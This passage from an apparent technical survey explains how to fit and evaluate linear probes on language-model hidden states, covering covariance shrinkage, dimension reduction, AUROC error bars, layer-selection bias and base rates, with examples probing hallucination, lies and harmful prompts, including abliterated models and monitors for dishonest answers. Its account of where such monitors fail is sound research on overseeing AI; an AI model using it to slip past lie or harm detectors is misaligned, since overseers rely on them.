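The pseudoinverse removes the component of the mean difference that ridge regularisation keeps as the penalty shrinks to zero. In the example, the pseudoinverse gives $(1,1,0)$, which is perpendicular to the ridge limit $(0,0,1)$. The two directions are always perpendicular when both are nonzero, even though in code both methods look like minor numerical fixes to the same formula.

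Qu found a more extreme version of this problem in seven kernel methods related to Fisher's. A kernel method writes each direction as a weighted sum of training examples, so it has one coefficient per example instead of one per dimension. The within-class matrix then subtracts each class's average from the coefficients, which sends any pattern that is constant within classes to zero. Differences between classes consist entirely of such patterns, so the truncated pseudo-inverse removes all information about those differences. In ordinary two-class Fisher analysis, it removes only the part of $\hat\delta$ outside the span.

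Qu proved that when every class has the same number of examples, as is usual in few-example evaluations, one of the seven methods computes the eigenvectors of a zero matrix, so its output was rounding error. Running the same code with a different number of processor threads changed that method's accuracy by up to 57 percentage points and the accuracy of the other truncated methods by up to 12. Qu's early code had included a small ridge, but Qu removed it because three of the methods gave identical results with it, and only later worked out that a vanishing ridge should make them identical. Putting back a ridge, with its strength chosen by cross-validation, beat the best of the seven original methods in 45 of 48 settings.

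### Ridge and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

With a ridge that isn't tiny, the direction is

$$w_\lambda = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta.$$

Along an eigenvector with estimated variance $e_k$, the component of $w_\lambda$ is the mean difference divided by $e_k+\lambda$. If $e_k$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the weight is close to Fisher's. If $e_k$ is much smaller, the divisor is about $\lambda$ regardless of $e_k$, as in the mean-difference direction. The ridge therefore keeps the divisor from falling below $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ is much larger than every $e_k$, $w_\lambda$ is nearly proportional to the mean difference.

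A raw value of $\lambda$ means little by itself. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express it in multiples of $\tau$, the average of the diagonal entries of $S$. Given the variances they measured, $\lambda=1$ is about $100\tau$ in their Llama model, which gives nearly the mean difference, but less than $0.001\tau$ in their Gemma model, which is close to no ridge at all. In their experiments an intermediate ridge gave the highest held-out AUROC. They also note that the ridge is a form of shrinkage, since $S+\lambda I$ is proportional to

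$$(1-\gamma)S+\gamma\tau I,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is the raw estimate, and at $\gamma=1$ it is a matrix with the same total variance spread equally over all directions.

Nobody has to invert a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to compute $w_\lambda$. If the rows of $X$ are the deviations $x_i$, then

$$(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\hat\delta-X^\top\big(XX^\top+(n-2)\lambda I\big)^{-1}X\hat\delta\Big],$$

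which requires solving only a 200 × 200 system. Ridge regression on the 0/1 labels also gives a multiple of $w_\lambda$, after adjusting the penalty for the sample size.

A ridge does more than make the matrix invertible, because the means contain errors too. Suppose a researcher knew $\Sigma$ exactly and estimated only the means, from $n$ examples divided equally between the classes. If the true Fisher direction has a $d'$ of $D$, the estimated one has a $d'$ of roughly

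$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2+4d/n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $D=2$, 4,096 dimensions and 200 examples, this is 0.43, so the AUROC is 0.62 instead of 0.92. The error in any one direction is small, but multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives thousands of low-variance directions their full say, and their errors add up. A ridge reduces the weight of these directions. It also loses any class difference they contain, so it helps most when the classes differ along directions of larger variance.

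Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, derived a formula for $\gamma$ that needs no validation data. They chose the value that minimises the expected squared error of the shrunken matrix. Leaving aside small corrections for the estimated means, it is

$$\hat\gamma=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\lVert x_ix_i^\top-S\rVert^2}{\lVert S-\tau I\rVert^2}\right\},$$

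where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator estimates how much $S$ would vary from one sample to another, and the denominator measures how far $S$ is from the simpler matrix. Noisy estimates thus get more shrinkage. However, the formula minimises the error of the matrix, and a different $\gamma$ may give the best AUROC.

Qu points out that some libraries shrink the covariance of each class separately, which fails with two examples per class. The two deviations from the class mean are then negatives of each other and have identical outer products, so the numerator of $\hat\gamma$ is zero and the formula applies no shrinkage. Pooling the deviations from all classes before computing $\hat\gamma$ avoids this.

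### Ignoring the correlations

The diagonal rule, a version of Fisher's method that uses only variances, gives coordinate $j$ the weight $\hat\delta_j/s_j^2$, where $s_j^2$ is the coordinate's within-class variance. It requires estimating 4,096 variances, and 200 examples are enough to estimate each one reasonably well.

The best-known argument for this rule comes from Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function*. They considered two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and asked how badly each rule could do over a broad set of covariance matrices. When dimensions grow faster than examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse tends to one half, which is no better than guessing. The diagonal rule avoids this fate if the means are well estimated. In terms of $d'$, it then keeps at least a fraction

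$$\frac{2\sqrt K}{1+K}$$

of what the true Fisher direction would achieve, where $K$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For $K=4$ the guarantee is 80%, but for $K=100$ it is only 20%. Coordinates of hidden states can be strongly correlated, so the theorem promises little here, although the diagonal rule may do much better than its worst case.

The condition on the means also matters. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that the diagonal rule can also do no better than random guessing if it uses every coordinate, because the errors in thousands of estimated means accumulate. They proposed keeping only the coordinates where the class means differ most clearly.

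### Reducing the dimensions first

Instead of changing the covariance estimate, a researcher can reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training examples vary most. If the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ of these, Fisher's method in the reduced space gives

$$w=V_k\,(V_k^\top S V_k)^{-1}V_k^\top\hat\delta.$$

The number of components kept, $k$, must be well below the number of examples for the inverse to be stable. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not the classes differ along them. In the hallucination data of Lee and colleagues, the mean-difference direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, principal-component-style reduction to five dimensions reached an AUROC of 0.795, while partial least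 squares, which chooses directions that covary with the label, reached 0.926. Keeping more components narrows the difference. With 100 components, logistic regression averaged 0.929 over all the datasets, compared with 0.952 in the full space.

Partial least squares is a strong option when there are few labels. Lee and colleagues found that with at most 200 training examples, three of its components did better than logistic regression on all the dimensions. With 500 or more, using all the dimensions was better. Partial least squares uses the labels to choose its directions, so a researcher has to refit it inside every training fold.

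### Coordinates with very large values

Every remedy above except the diagonal rule depends on the scale of the coordinates, and some coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found a handful of activations as much as 100,000 times larger than the rest, mostly at particular tokens such as the first. Their values hardly depend on the input. But if the analyst averages over tokens, the first token's huge value is divided by the number of tokens, so the averaged coordinate varies with the length of the text.

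For example, suppose we have 100 examples per class and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 4,095 have variance 1 and one has variance 40,000. The high-variance coordinate accounts for 91% of the total variance and raises $\tau$ from 1 to about 10.8.

| Remedy | On the raw coordinates | After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Sampling error in the large coordinate (about 28) outweighs the error in all the others combined (about 9) | Equals the diagonal rule, apart from the difference between total and within-class variances |
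| Ridge with $\lambda=\tau$ | Nearly removes the large coordinate, but a floor of 10.8 hides differences in variance among the others | The floor is 1, the typical variance of a coordinate |
| Ledoit–Wolf | Shrinkage falls to about 1%, almost none for the ordinary coordinates | Shrinkage is close to 100%, as it should be for uncorrelated coordinates |
| Diagonal covariance | Divides the large coordinate by its own variance | No change |
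| Principal components | The first component is the large coordinate, so a rule that keeps 90% of the variance keeps nothing else | Components reflect correlations instead of scale |

The Ledoit–Wolf result is perhaps the least expected. The large coordinate puts $S$ very far from an equal-variance matrix, which inflates the denominator of $\hat\gamma$ and so makes $\hat\gamma$ small. The large coordinate needs little shrinkage because its variance is easy to estimate, but the formula applies the same $\gamma$ to the other 4,095 coordinates, which need a lot.

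Dividing by the standard deviation, which programmers call standardisation, changes the end point of the ridge family. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the variances used for scaling, a ridge on the standardised coordinates corresponds in the original ones to

$$w=(S+\lambda D)^{-1}\hat\delta.$$

Standardising the features does not change the Fisher scores when $S$ is invertible and there is no ridge. With a ridge, the direction computed on standardised features tends to the diagonal rule $D^{-1}\hat\delta$ as $\lambda$ grows, instead of the mean difference. Two papers that report "shrinkage LDA" may therefore use different classifiers if only one standardised.

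Standardisation also has drawbacks. It enlarges coordinates that barely vary, even if they contain only noise, and it can't isolate a high-variance direction that runs across many coordinates, since each may have an ordinary variance. Sadeghi and Becker worked with unstandardised hidden states and found that the mean difference in Gemma contains a large component that doesn't help separate the classes or steer the model. In their setting, the ridge could suppress such a component whatever its orientation, because it uses the full covariance matrix.

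### A procedure that uses only training data

The test set has to stay out of every estimate, including the standard deviations, $\tau$, the principal components and the amount of shrinkage. The function `fit` below uses only the examples it receives, and the procedure uses the test set only once.

```
function fit(H, y, gamma):
    m, s  = mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of H
            (drop coordinates with s = 0)
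    Z     = (H - m) / s
    mu1   = mean of Z where y = 1
    mu0   = mean of Z where y = 0
    X     = each row of Z minus the mean of its own class
    S     = X'X / (n - 2)
    tau   = trace(S) / number of coordinates
    solve ((1 - gamma) S + gamma tau I) w = mu1 - mu0
    return w / s                      # weights for raw hidden states

divide the examples into train, calibration and test,
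    keeping related examples together

for each candidate (layer, pooling, gamma), with gamma > 0:
    for each fold of train, again keeping related examples together:
        w = fit(train without the fold, gamma)
        record the AUROC of w . h on the fold
choose the candidate with the highest average AUROC

w         = fit(train, chosen gamma)
threshold = 99th percentile of w . h over calibration negatives
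report AUROC, TPR and FPR on test, once
```

The calibration examples are used to set the threshold because training scores are unreliable for this. With weak shrinkage, the training scores of each class bunch together, so a threshold that misclassifies 1% of the training negatives may misclassify a much larger share of new ones. Estimating a 1% false positive rate also takes at least several hundred negatives. A researcher who can't spare data for the inner loop can fix the layer and pooling beforehand, standardise the features, and compute $\gamma$ with the Ledoit–Wolf formula.

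### How much the correction gains in practice

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on a behaviour-related label. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The examples come in pairs, with a factual and a hallucinated answer supplied for the same input. The table repeats their average AUROCs, taken at the best layer for each of the nine combinations, and adds a result for whitening:

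| Classifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage LDA (Ledoit–Wolf) | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then the same logistic regression | 0.790 |

They standardised every coordinate first, so the 0.834 comes from something close to the diagonal rule. Standardisation had already accounted for the variances, so most of the improvement to 0.920 must come from correcting for correlations.

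With unlimited data, whitening (multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$) would be harmless, because logistic regression could undo it. Here it reduced performance by 0.162, which Lee and colleagues attribute to amplified noise in low-variance directions. Without whitening, the L2 penalty discourages the classifier from using these directions, because doing so takes large weights. Whitening removes that protection and magnifies the noise, just as an exact $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnified the errors in the means above.

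Lee and colleagues suggest that the hidden states' departures from normality may explain the remaining gap between shrinkage LDA and logistic regression. Logistic regression also had an advantage in the comparison, because they tried several values for its penalty strength, while the Ledoit–Wolf formula doesn't use AUROC to set the shrinkage. A tuned ridge might close part of the gap. A curved boundary probably doesn't explain it, since a small neural network on the same hidden states matched logistic regression to within 0.002 in every combination.

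These results hold for paired, supplied answers. In a pilot with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated itself, the mean difference from the paired data had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance. Its cosine with the mean difference of the generated answers was −0.095, so the two were almost perpendicular. No covariance estimate could have fixed this, because the mean difference had changed.

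Qu's experiments show that shrinkage LDA can also lose to the mean difference. The task was to sort short texts by topic or intent, with 2 to 10 examples per class, using embeddings from three models. Qu compared shrinkage LDA with logistic regression and with assigning each text to the nearest class mean, which for two classes is the mean-difference direction with a threshold at the midpoint. On E5-Mistral, an embedding model built from a decoder (the type of transformer that generates text), shrinkage LDA won all 16 comparisons against each rival. On BGE-large, which lets every token attend to the whole text, it lost all 16 to the nearest class mean. With five examples for each of 77 banking intents, the accuracies were:

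| Classifier | BGE-large (1,024 dimensions) | E5-Mistral (4,096) | E5-Mistral reduced to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 0.846 | 0.602 | 0.633 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.719 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.821 | 0.760 | 0.754 |

Reducing E5-Mistral's embeddings to 1,024 principal components barely changed the ranking, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more dimensions. Qu thinks that distances between the raw embeddings reflect meaning poorly, and that correcting for the covariance fixes much of this. E5-Mistral is the more relevant case because most models that researchers probe are also decoders. But it is the only decoder in the study, its makers trained it further to produce embeddings, and the labels describe text topics instead of model behaviour. For other models, Qu suggests that a covariance correction may be worth trying if the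 nearest-class-mean classifier does much worse than logistic regression in a pilot, but hasn't tested this as a general rule.

Weights based on an estimated covariance can do slightly worse than equal weights, even with only a few dozen dimensions. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate truth probe at every layer of six models, each reading the output of one attention head. Each example therefore has 28 to 64 scores, one per layer, and Fisher's method can find weights for combining them. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the best single layer, chosen on training data, had a mean AUROC of 0.875. Fisher weights and a plain average of the layers' scores both had a mean of 0.896, with the plain average ahead by less than 0.001. The layers' scores overlap so much that unequal weights could add little. Even on the training data, Fisher's $d'$ was only 2 to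 12% higher than the plain average's.

Guo and colleagues then refitted the Fisher weights on one sixteenth of the training data, without changing the probes. Without shrinkage, the AUROC fell below that of the plain average in all 18 combinations, by 0.002 to 0.092. Shrinkage removed the deficit, but they chose its strength using the held-out results, so this is a best case. On the training data, the apparent advantage of the Fisher weights grew to between 12 and 59%.

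## Why a high AUROC on a small labelled set can mislead

Guo and colleagues fitted at most 64 weights, and that was enough to make their training results too optimistic. A probe on hidden states has thousands of weights, so on a small labelled set it can reach a training AUROC of 1 even if the labels are random.

### Perfect scores on the training data

With 200 labelled examples and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a linear classifier can reach a training AUROC of 1 even if the labels are random. To give every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, we solve 200 equations, $w\cdot h_i = y_i$, for the 4,096 weights in $w$. Unless one of the hidden states is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any choice of scores $y_i$.

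Separation stays easy well past the point where examples outnumber dimensions. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent, the share of all $2^n$ labellings is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The share is 1 up to $n=d$ and exactly one half at $n=2d$. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for large samples. With 4,096 dimensions, this gives a share of 98% for 8,000 examples and about 1% for 8,400. A threshold adds one dimension, which hardly changes these figures. So with a few hundred or even a few thousand examples, perfect separation of the training set is no evidence that the hidden states carry the label.

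The mean difference also has an inflated training AUROC, even though it isn't chosen to maximise separation of the training examples. Every positive example is part of the positive mean, so it scores higher on the fitted direction than a new positive would. If the labels are random, the classes are equal in size and the hidden states vary equally in $k$ directions, the training $d'$ from $n$ examples is about $2\sqrt{k/n}$. With $n=200$ and $k=4{,}096$ that is 9, and the training AUROC is practically 1. In real hidden states, most of the variance lies in far fewer directions, but even $k=50$ gives a training AUROC of 0.76, against 0.5 on new examples.

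A held-out test set removes this inflation, but the AUROC measured on it can mislead too.

### The standard error of a test AUROC

A held-out AUROC depends on which examples happened to land in the test set. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a standard error for it. With $n_1$ positives, $n_0$ negatives and an AUROC of $A$,

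$$\text{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms are needed because the pairs behind an AUROC overlap. A single low-scoring positive spoils its pairs with many negatives at once, so 20 positives and 20 negatives make 400 pairs but contain much less information than 400 independent comparisons. If the scores follow exponential distributions, then

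$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

An AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.051 with 20 examples per class and 0.016 with 200. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.80 to 1.00 with 20 examples per class and 0.87 to 0.93 with 200. With only 20 per class, most of the differences between methods in the previous section would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

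The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. With 20 positives, raising the number of negatives from 20 to 2,000 only lowers the standard error from 0.051 to 0.046. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, it would fall further, to about 0.034. The improvement is still limited, because extra negatives give no information about how other positives would score.

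The formula fails at an AUROC of exactly 1. $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $A^2$ all equal 1, so every term is zero and so is the standard error. The bootstrap, which many researchers use instead, has the same defect. It draws new test sets from the existing one with replacement, recomputes the AUROC each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. If every positive in the test set outscores every negative, the same holds in every redrawn set, so the interval runs from 1 to 1.

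An imperfect classifier can separate a small test set perfectly fairly often. With normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.95, it separates 10 positives from 10 negatives perfectly about 18% of the time. Fixing a threshold beforehand and counting errors is more informative. If 20 of 20 positives exceed that threshold, the exact binomial 95% lower confidence bound on the true positive rate is 86%. For 200 of 200, the bound is 98.5%.

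### Error bars from cross-validation

When labels are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set, so that each example is used for testing once. This makes better use of the data, but the number of labelled examples still limits how precisely they can estimate performance.

Brain-imaging researchers have measured the resulting errors. Their problem resembles probing, with many measurements per scan and few labelled scans. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two Gaussian classes and trained a linear support vector machine, with the separation tuned so that its accuracy was about 75%. He compared the accuracy from cross-validation with the accuracy on 10,000 new examples, repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times. He summarises the errors to expect, as the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as follows:

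| Labelled examples | Error in cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

These are errors in accuracy, so they don't convert directly to AUROC. Unstable training explains little of them. When Varoquaux repeated the simulation with the best possible classifier, computed from the true distributions instead of trained, the errors were about the same size. He also found errors of at least ±10 points on real brain scans when he cross-validated on half the data and checked the resulting accuracy against the other half.

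Error bars are often computed from the standard error across folds, which makes them too narrow because the folds share training examples and sometimes test examples. Varoquaux tried 50 random splits of 100 examples, each holding out 20%. The standard error across splits was ±2.0 points, while the actual error was ±8.1. The 50 splits produce 1,000 test predictions, but only for the same 100 examples, so adding splits shrinks the calculated error bar without adding information. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of molecules, adapted this simulation to AUROC and found the same problem.

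A classifier can also score above chance on a small dataset that contains no signal. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of Gaussian noise, split each into two arbitrary classes, and applied linear discriminant analysis, naive Bayes and a support vector machine with 10-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 examples, accuracies could reach 70%. Using 5 folds instead of 10, or repeating the cross-validation 20 times, did not noticeably reduce the spread of accuracies. Leave-one-out cross-validation increased it, most of all for linear discriminant analysis.

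They therefore recommend comparing a result with a threshold that depends on the sample size, not with 50%. Under a binomial model, an accuracy has to reach 67.5% with 40 examples, 62% with 100 or 58% with 200 to be significant at the 1% level. Combrisson and Jerbi note that the binomial model can be too lenient after cross-validation, because the predictions aren't independent, and that refitting on shuffled labels avoids this assumption. For a fixed classifier on a separate test set, the AUROC has a simple standard error when there is no signal:

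$$\text{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

With 20 examples per class it is 0.092, so about one useless classifier in twenty gets a test AUROC above 0.65.

### Picking the best layer on the test set

That one-in-twenty chance becomes a near certainty if a researcher tries enough classifiers. Suppose no layer of a 32-layer model contains information about the label, and we test one probe per layer on 10 positives and 10 negatives. Each AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard error of 0.132. The largest of 32 independent normal variables is on average 2.07 standard deviations above their mean, so we expect the best layer to have an AUROC of about $0.5+2.07\times 0.132\approx 0.77$. Trying three pooling rules at each layer gives 96 candidates and raises the expected best AUROC to about 0.83.

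Real layers are not independent, because each one adds an update to the same residual stream. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar hidden states and tend to rank the test examples similarly. If the AUROCs of every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the excess over 0.5 is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The last column below uses $\rho=0.8$ as an illustration.

| Test examples per class | SE without signal | Expected best of 32, independent layers | Expected best of 32, correlation 0.8 |
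|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Choosing a direction's sign on the test set also inflates the AUROC. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.4, a researcher can flip it and report 0.6. With no signal and 10 examples per class, flipping every direction that falls below 0.5 gives an average AUROC of 0.61 instead of 0.5.

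Varoquaux measured the effect of such choices on real data with correlated candidates. He took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and inverted the labels in every second session so that no classifier should beat 50% accuracy. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest accuracy rose to 57% with 6 sessions and 71% with 4. Someone who reported only the best combination from 4 sessions would have appeared to have a clear finding.

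Journals can add another round of selection, since high accuracies are easier to publish. Varoquaux compared accuracies across several reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that small studies typically reported higher accuracies than large ones. The median sample size of the studies was 89. Selection could explain this pattern, but larger studies also tend to have more varied participants, which makes prediction harder.

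If there are enough examples for a separate test set, the procedure in the previous section solves the layer problem, because cross-validation inside the training data makes every choice. If there aren't, nested cross-validation lets each example serve for testing without taking part in the choice that is tested on it:

```
for each outer fold:
    rest = all examples outside this fold
    for each candidate (layer, pooling, gamma):
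        cross-validate the candidate within rest
    choose the candidate with the highest average AUROC
    w = fit(rest, chosen candidate)
    record the AUROC of w . h on the outer fold
report the average over the outer folds
```

Nested cross-validation over 32 layers, three pooling rules and five amounts of shrinkage, with five folds in each loop, takes about 12,000 fits. This is practical because the model has to compute the hidden states only once, and each fit only requires solving a linear system with about as many equations as training examples.

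The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the average AUROC describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and not any particular direction. If the selected layers differ widely, the data aren't enough to identify the best one, even if the average AUROC is high. Computing an AUROC within each outer fold is also safer than pooling the scores from all of them, because each fold has its own $w$ and the scores may not be on a common scale. Leaving out one example at a time makes a per-fold AUROC impossible, because AUROC compares positive examples with negative ones.

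Nested cross-validation removes the optimism that comes from selection but not the sampling error, so an honest estimate from 40 examples is still imprecise.

### Many examples from a few templates

All the calculations so far assume independent examples. Researchers often enlarge a small dataset by writing several versions of each prompt or filling a template with different names and numbers. Ten paraphrases of one scenario tend to get similar scores, so they give less evidence about performance on new scenarios than ten different scenarios would.

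If each template has $m$ versions, and the scores of two versions of the same template have correlation $\rho$ within their class, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For example, 200 positives might consist of 20 templates with 10 versions each. If the correlation within a template is $\rho=0.8$, they provide about as much information as 24 independent positives. If the same is true of the negatives, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.046, rather than the 0.016 calculated by treating every prompt as independent. An ordinary bootstrap also underestimates the error because it resamples individual prompts. Resampling whole templates, with all their versions, gives a more realistic interval.

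Related examples can also raise the AUROC itself. For example, 20 templates, 10 for each class, might have hidden states that differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Under a random split, most templates have versions in both the training data and the test data. A classifier can then learn which templates are positive and reach an AUROC near 1 by recognising them in the test data. A grouped split keeps all versions of a template on one side, so the classifier is tested only on new templates and its AUROC averages 0.5. Varoquaux warns about the same error in brain imaging, where sessions from one person can end up on both sides of the split. The classifier may then identify the person instead of the condition.

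A random split can lower the AUROC if the two classes come in pairs. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data contain each fact twice, once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. If the honest version is in the training data and the deceptive one is in the test data, anything the classifier learned about the fact itself points to the wrong label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split avoids this.

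Examples should be grouped by the largest unit whose members share an origin that new data won't share. If one scenario has several templates, a researcher who wants to claim that a probe works on new scenarios needs to group by scenario rather than by template. Every loop of a nested cross-validation has to keep each group in a single fold, because otherwise the inner loop will tend to select layers that are useful for identifying templates. The number of groups also limits what can be learned. With 20 templates and five folds, each test fold has only four templates, however many versions of them there are.

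### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even a precisely measured AUROC doesn't tell us how many alarms will be true, since it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If a share $\pi$ of cases is positive, the share of alarms that are true, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a probe flags 80% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the probe flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 80 of the 1,079 flagged answers, or about 7%, are lies.

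| Share of positives | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

A balanced test set corresponds to the first row. Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged answers. They make up only about 1% of the traffic but include 80% of the lies, so a second monitor that needs more compute could check just those. Blocking them all automatically would block 12 or 13 honest answers for each lie.

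For half of the alarms to be true at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher needs about 3,700 independent negatives with no false alarms. Most labelled sets are far too small for this, but ordinary harmless traffic can often supply the negatives.

The AUROC also barely reflects performance at such low false positive rates. Rates below 1% cover one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe could detect almost no positives at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.98.

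### Similar AUROCs, different detection rates

Llorente-Saguer's study of harmful requests shows how large the difference can be. The main comparison covers 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family has a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, with the direction that produces refusals removed from its weights.

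For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, after removing final punctuation that would have revealed the label. Llorente-Saguer then chose the layer using another 50 prompts per class. The test set had 670 harmful prompts, including 300 from two sources not used for fitting, and 750 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 250 came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

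One direction was the mean difference. The other, called Soft-AUC, starts from the mean difference and improves it by gradient ascent on a smooth version of the AUROC:

$$\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big(w\cdot(h_i-h_j)\big),$$

where $i$ runs over positives, $j$ runs over negatives, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Replacing $\sigma$ with a step from 0 to 1 would give the ordinary count of correctly ordered pairs. The averages over the 12 models were:

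| Direction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Soft-AUC | 0.982 | 0.797 |

The 0.982 appears as the result for the mean difference in the paper's list of contributions, but as the result for Soft-AUC in its results section and per-model results. Although AUROC improves by only 0.007, the share of harmful prompts that get through at the 1% threshold falls from 29% to 20%.

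Much of this contrast arises because, near the ceiling, a small difference in AUROC corresponds to a larger difference in TPR. If scores were normal with equal spread in both classes, AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 would correspond to TPRs of 0.67 and 0.74, a gap of about 0.07, compared with the 0.09 observed. The observed gap is also an average over twelve models. Soft-AUC raised the TPR by at least 0.14 in six of them and by no more than 0.025 in the other six.

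The TPRs at a 1% false positive rate are much less certain than the AUROCs. For Soft-AUC on the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% bootstrap interval is 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC but 0.455 to 0.840 for TPR. One percent of the 750 harmless prompts is 7.5, so the threshold depends on the seventh and eighth highest scores among them. Llorente-Saguer also read the TPR off the test set's own ROC curve. In use, the threshold has to come from other data, so the false positive rate may be higher or lower than 1%. The bootstrap resamples the test prompts but keeps the fitted direction fixed, so it leaves out the variation that a different set of 200 training prompts would cause. The 12 models are also not 12 independent replications, because they come from four families and the same prompts were used for all of them.

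Other comparisons in the study show larger drops in TPR. When Llorente-Saguer applied the mean difference from the Gemma-3 base model to the instruction-following version, the AUROC was 0.922 and the TPR was 0.175, compared with 0.979 and 0.751 for that version's own direction. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and a TPR of 0.304 on the same test set. ShieldGemma's TPR was 0.80 to 0.95 when the negatives were ordinary Alpaca requests, but 0.15 to 0.31 when they came from XSTest. A TPR at 1% FPR therefore means little unless the paper also describes the negatives. Large classifiers don't necessarily have this weakness. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.998 and a TPR of 0.996, better than any of the probes.

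Llorente-Saguer also scored the test prompts along one random direction in each model, reporting the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. These values averaged 0.64 and reached 0.74. With 1,420 test prompts, the standard error would be about 0.015 if the direction carried no signal, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain these results. Harmful and harmless prompts in these collections apparently differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction partly separates them.

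### Training with a handful of positives

Fitting a probe to rare behaviour is more promising than these problems might suggest. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider whether a developer with thousands of records of normal behaviour and only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour should train on equal numbers of both or use all the normal records.

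They tested this on two tasks. One was to recognise spam emails from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives, using MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The answers in MASK came from the model itself, so the labels describe its actual behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 kinds of probe over 10 random splits, without setting aside any positives for tuning. The table shows how much the five best probes gained on average from using all the negatives:

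| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
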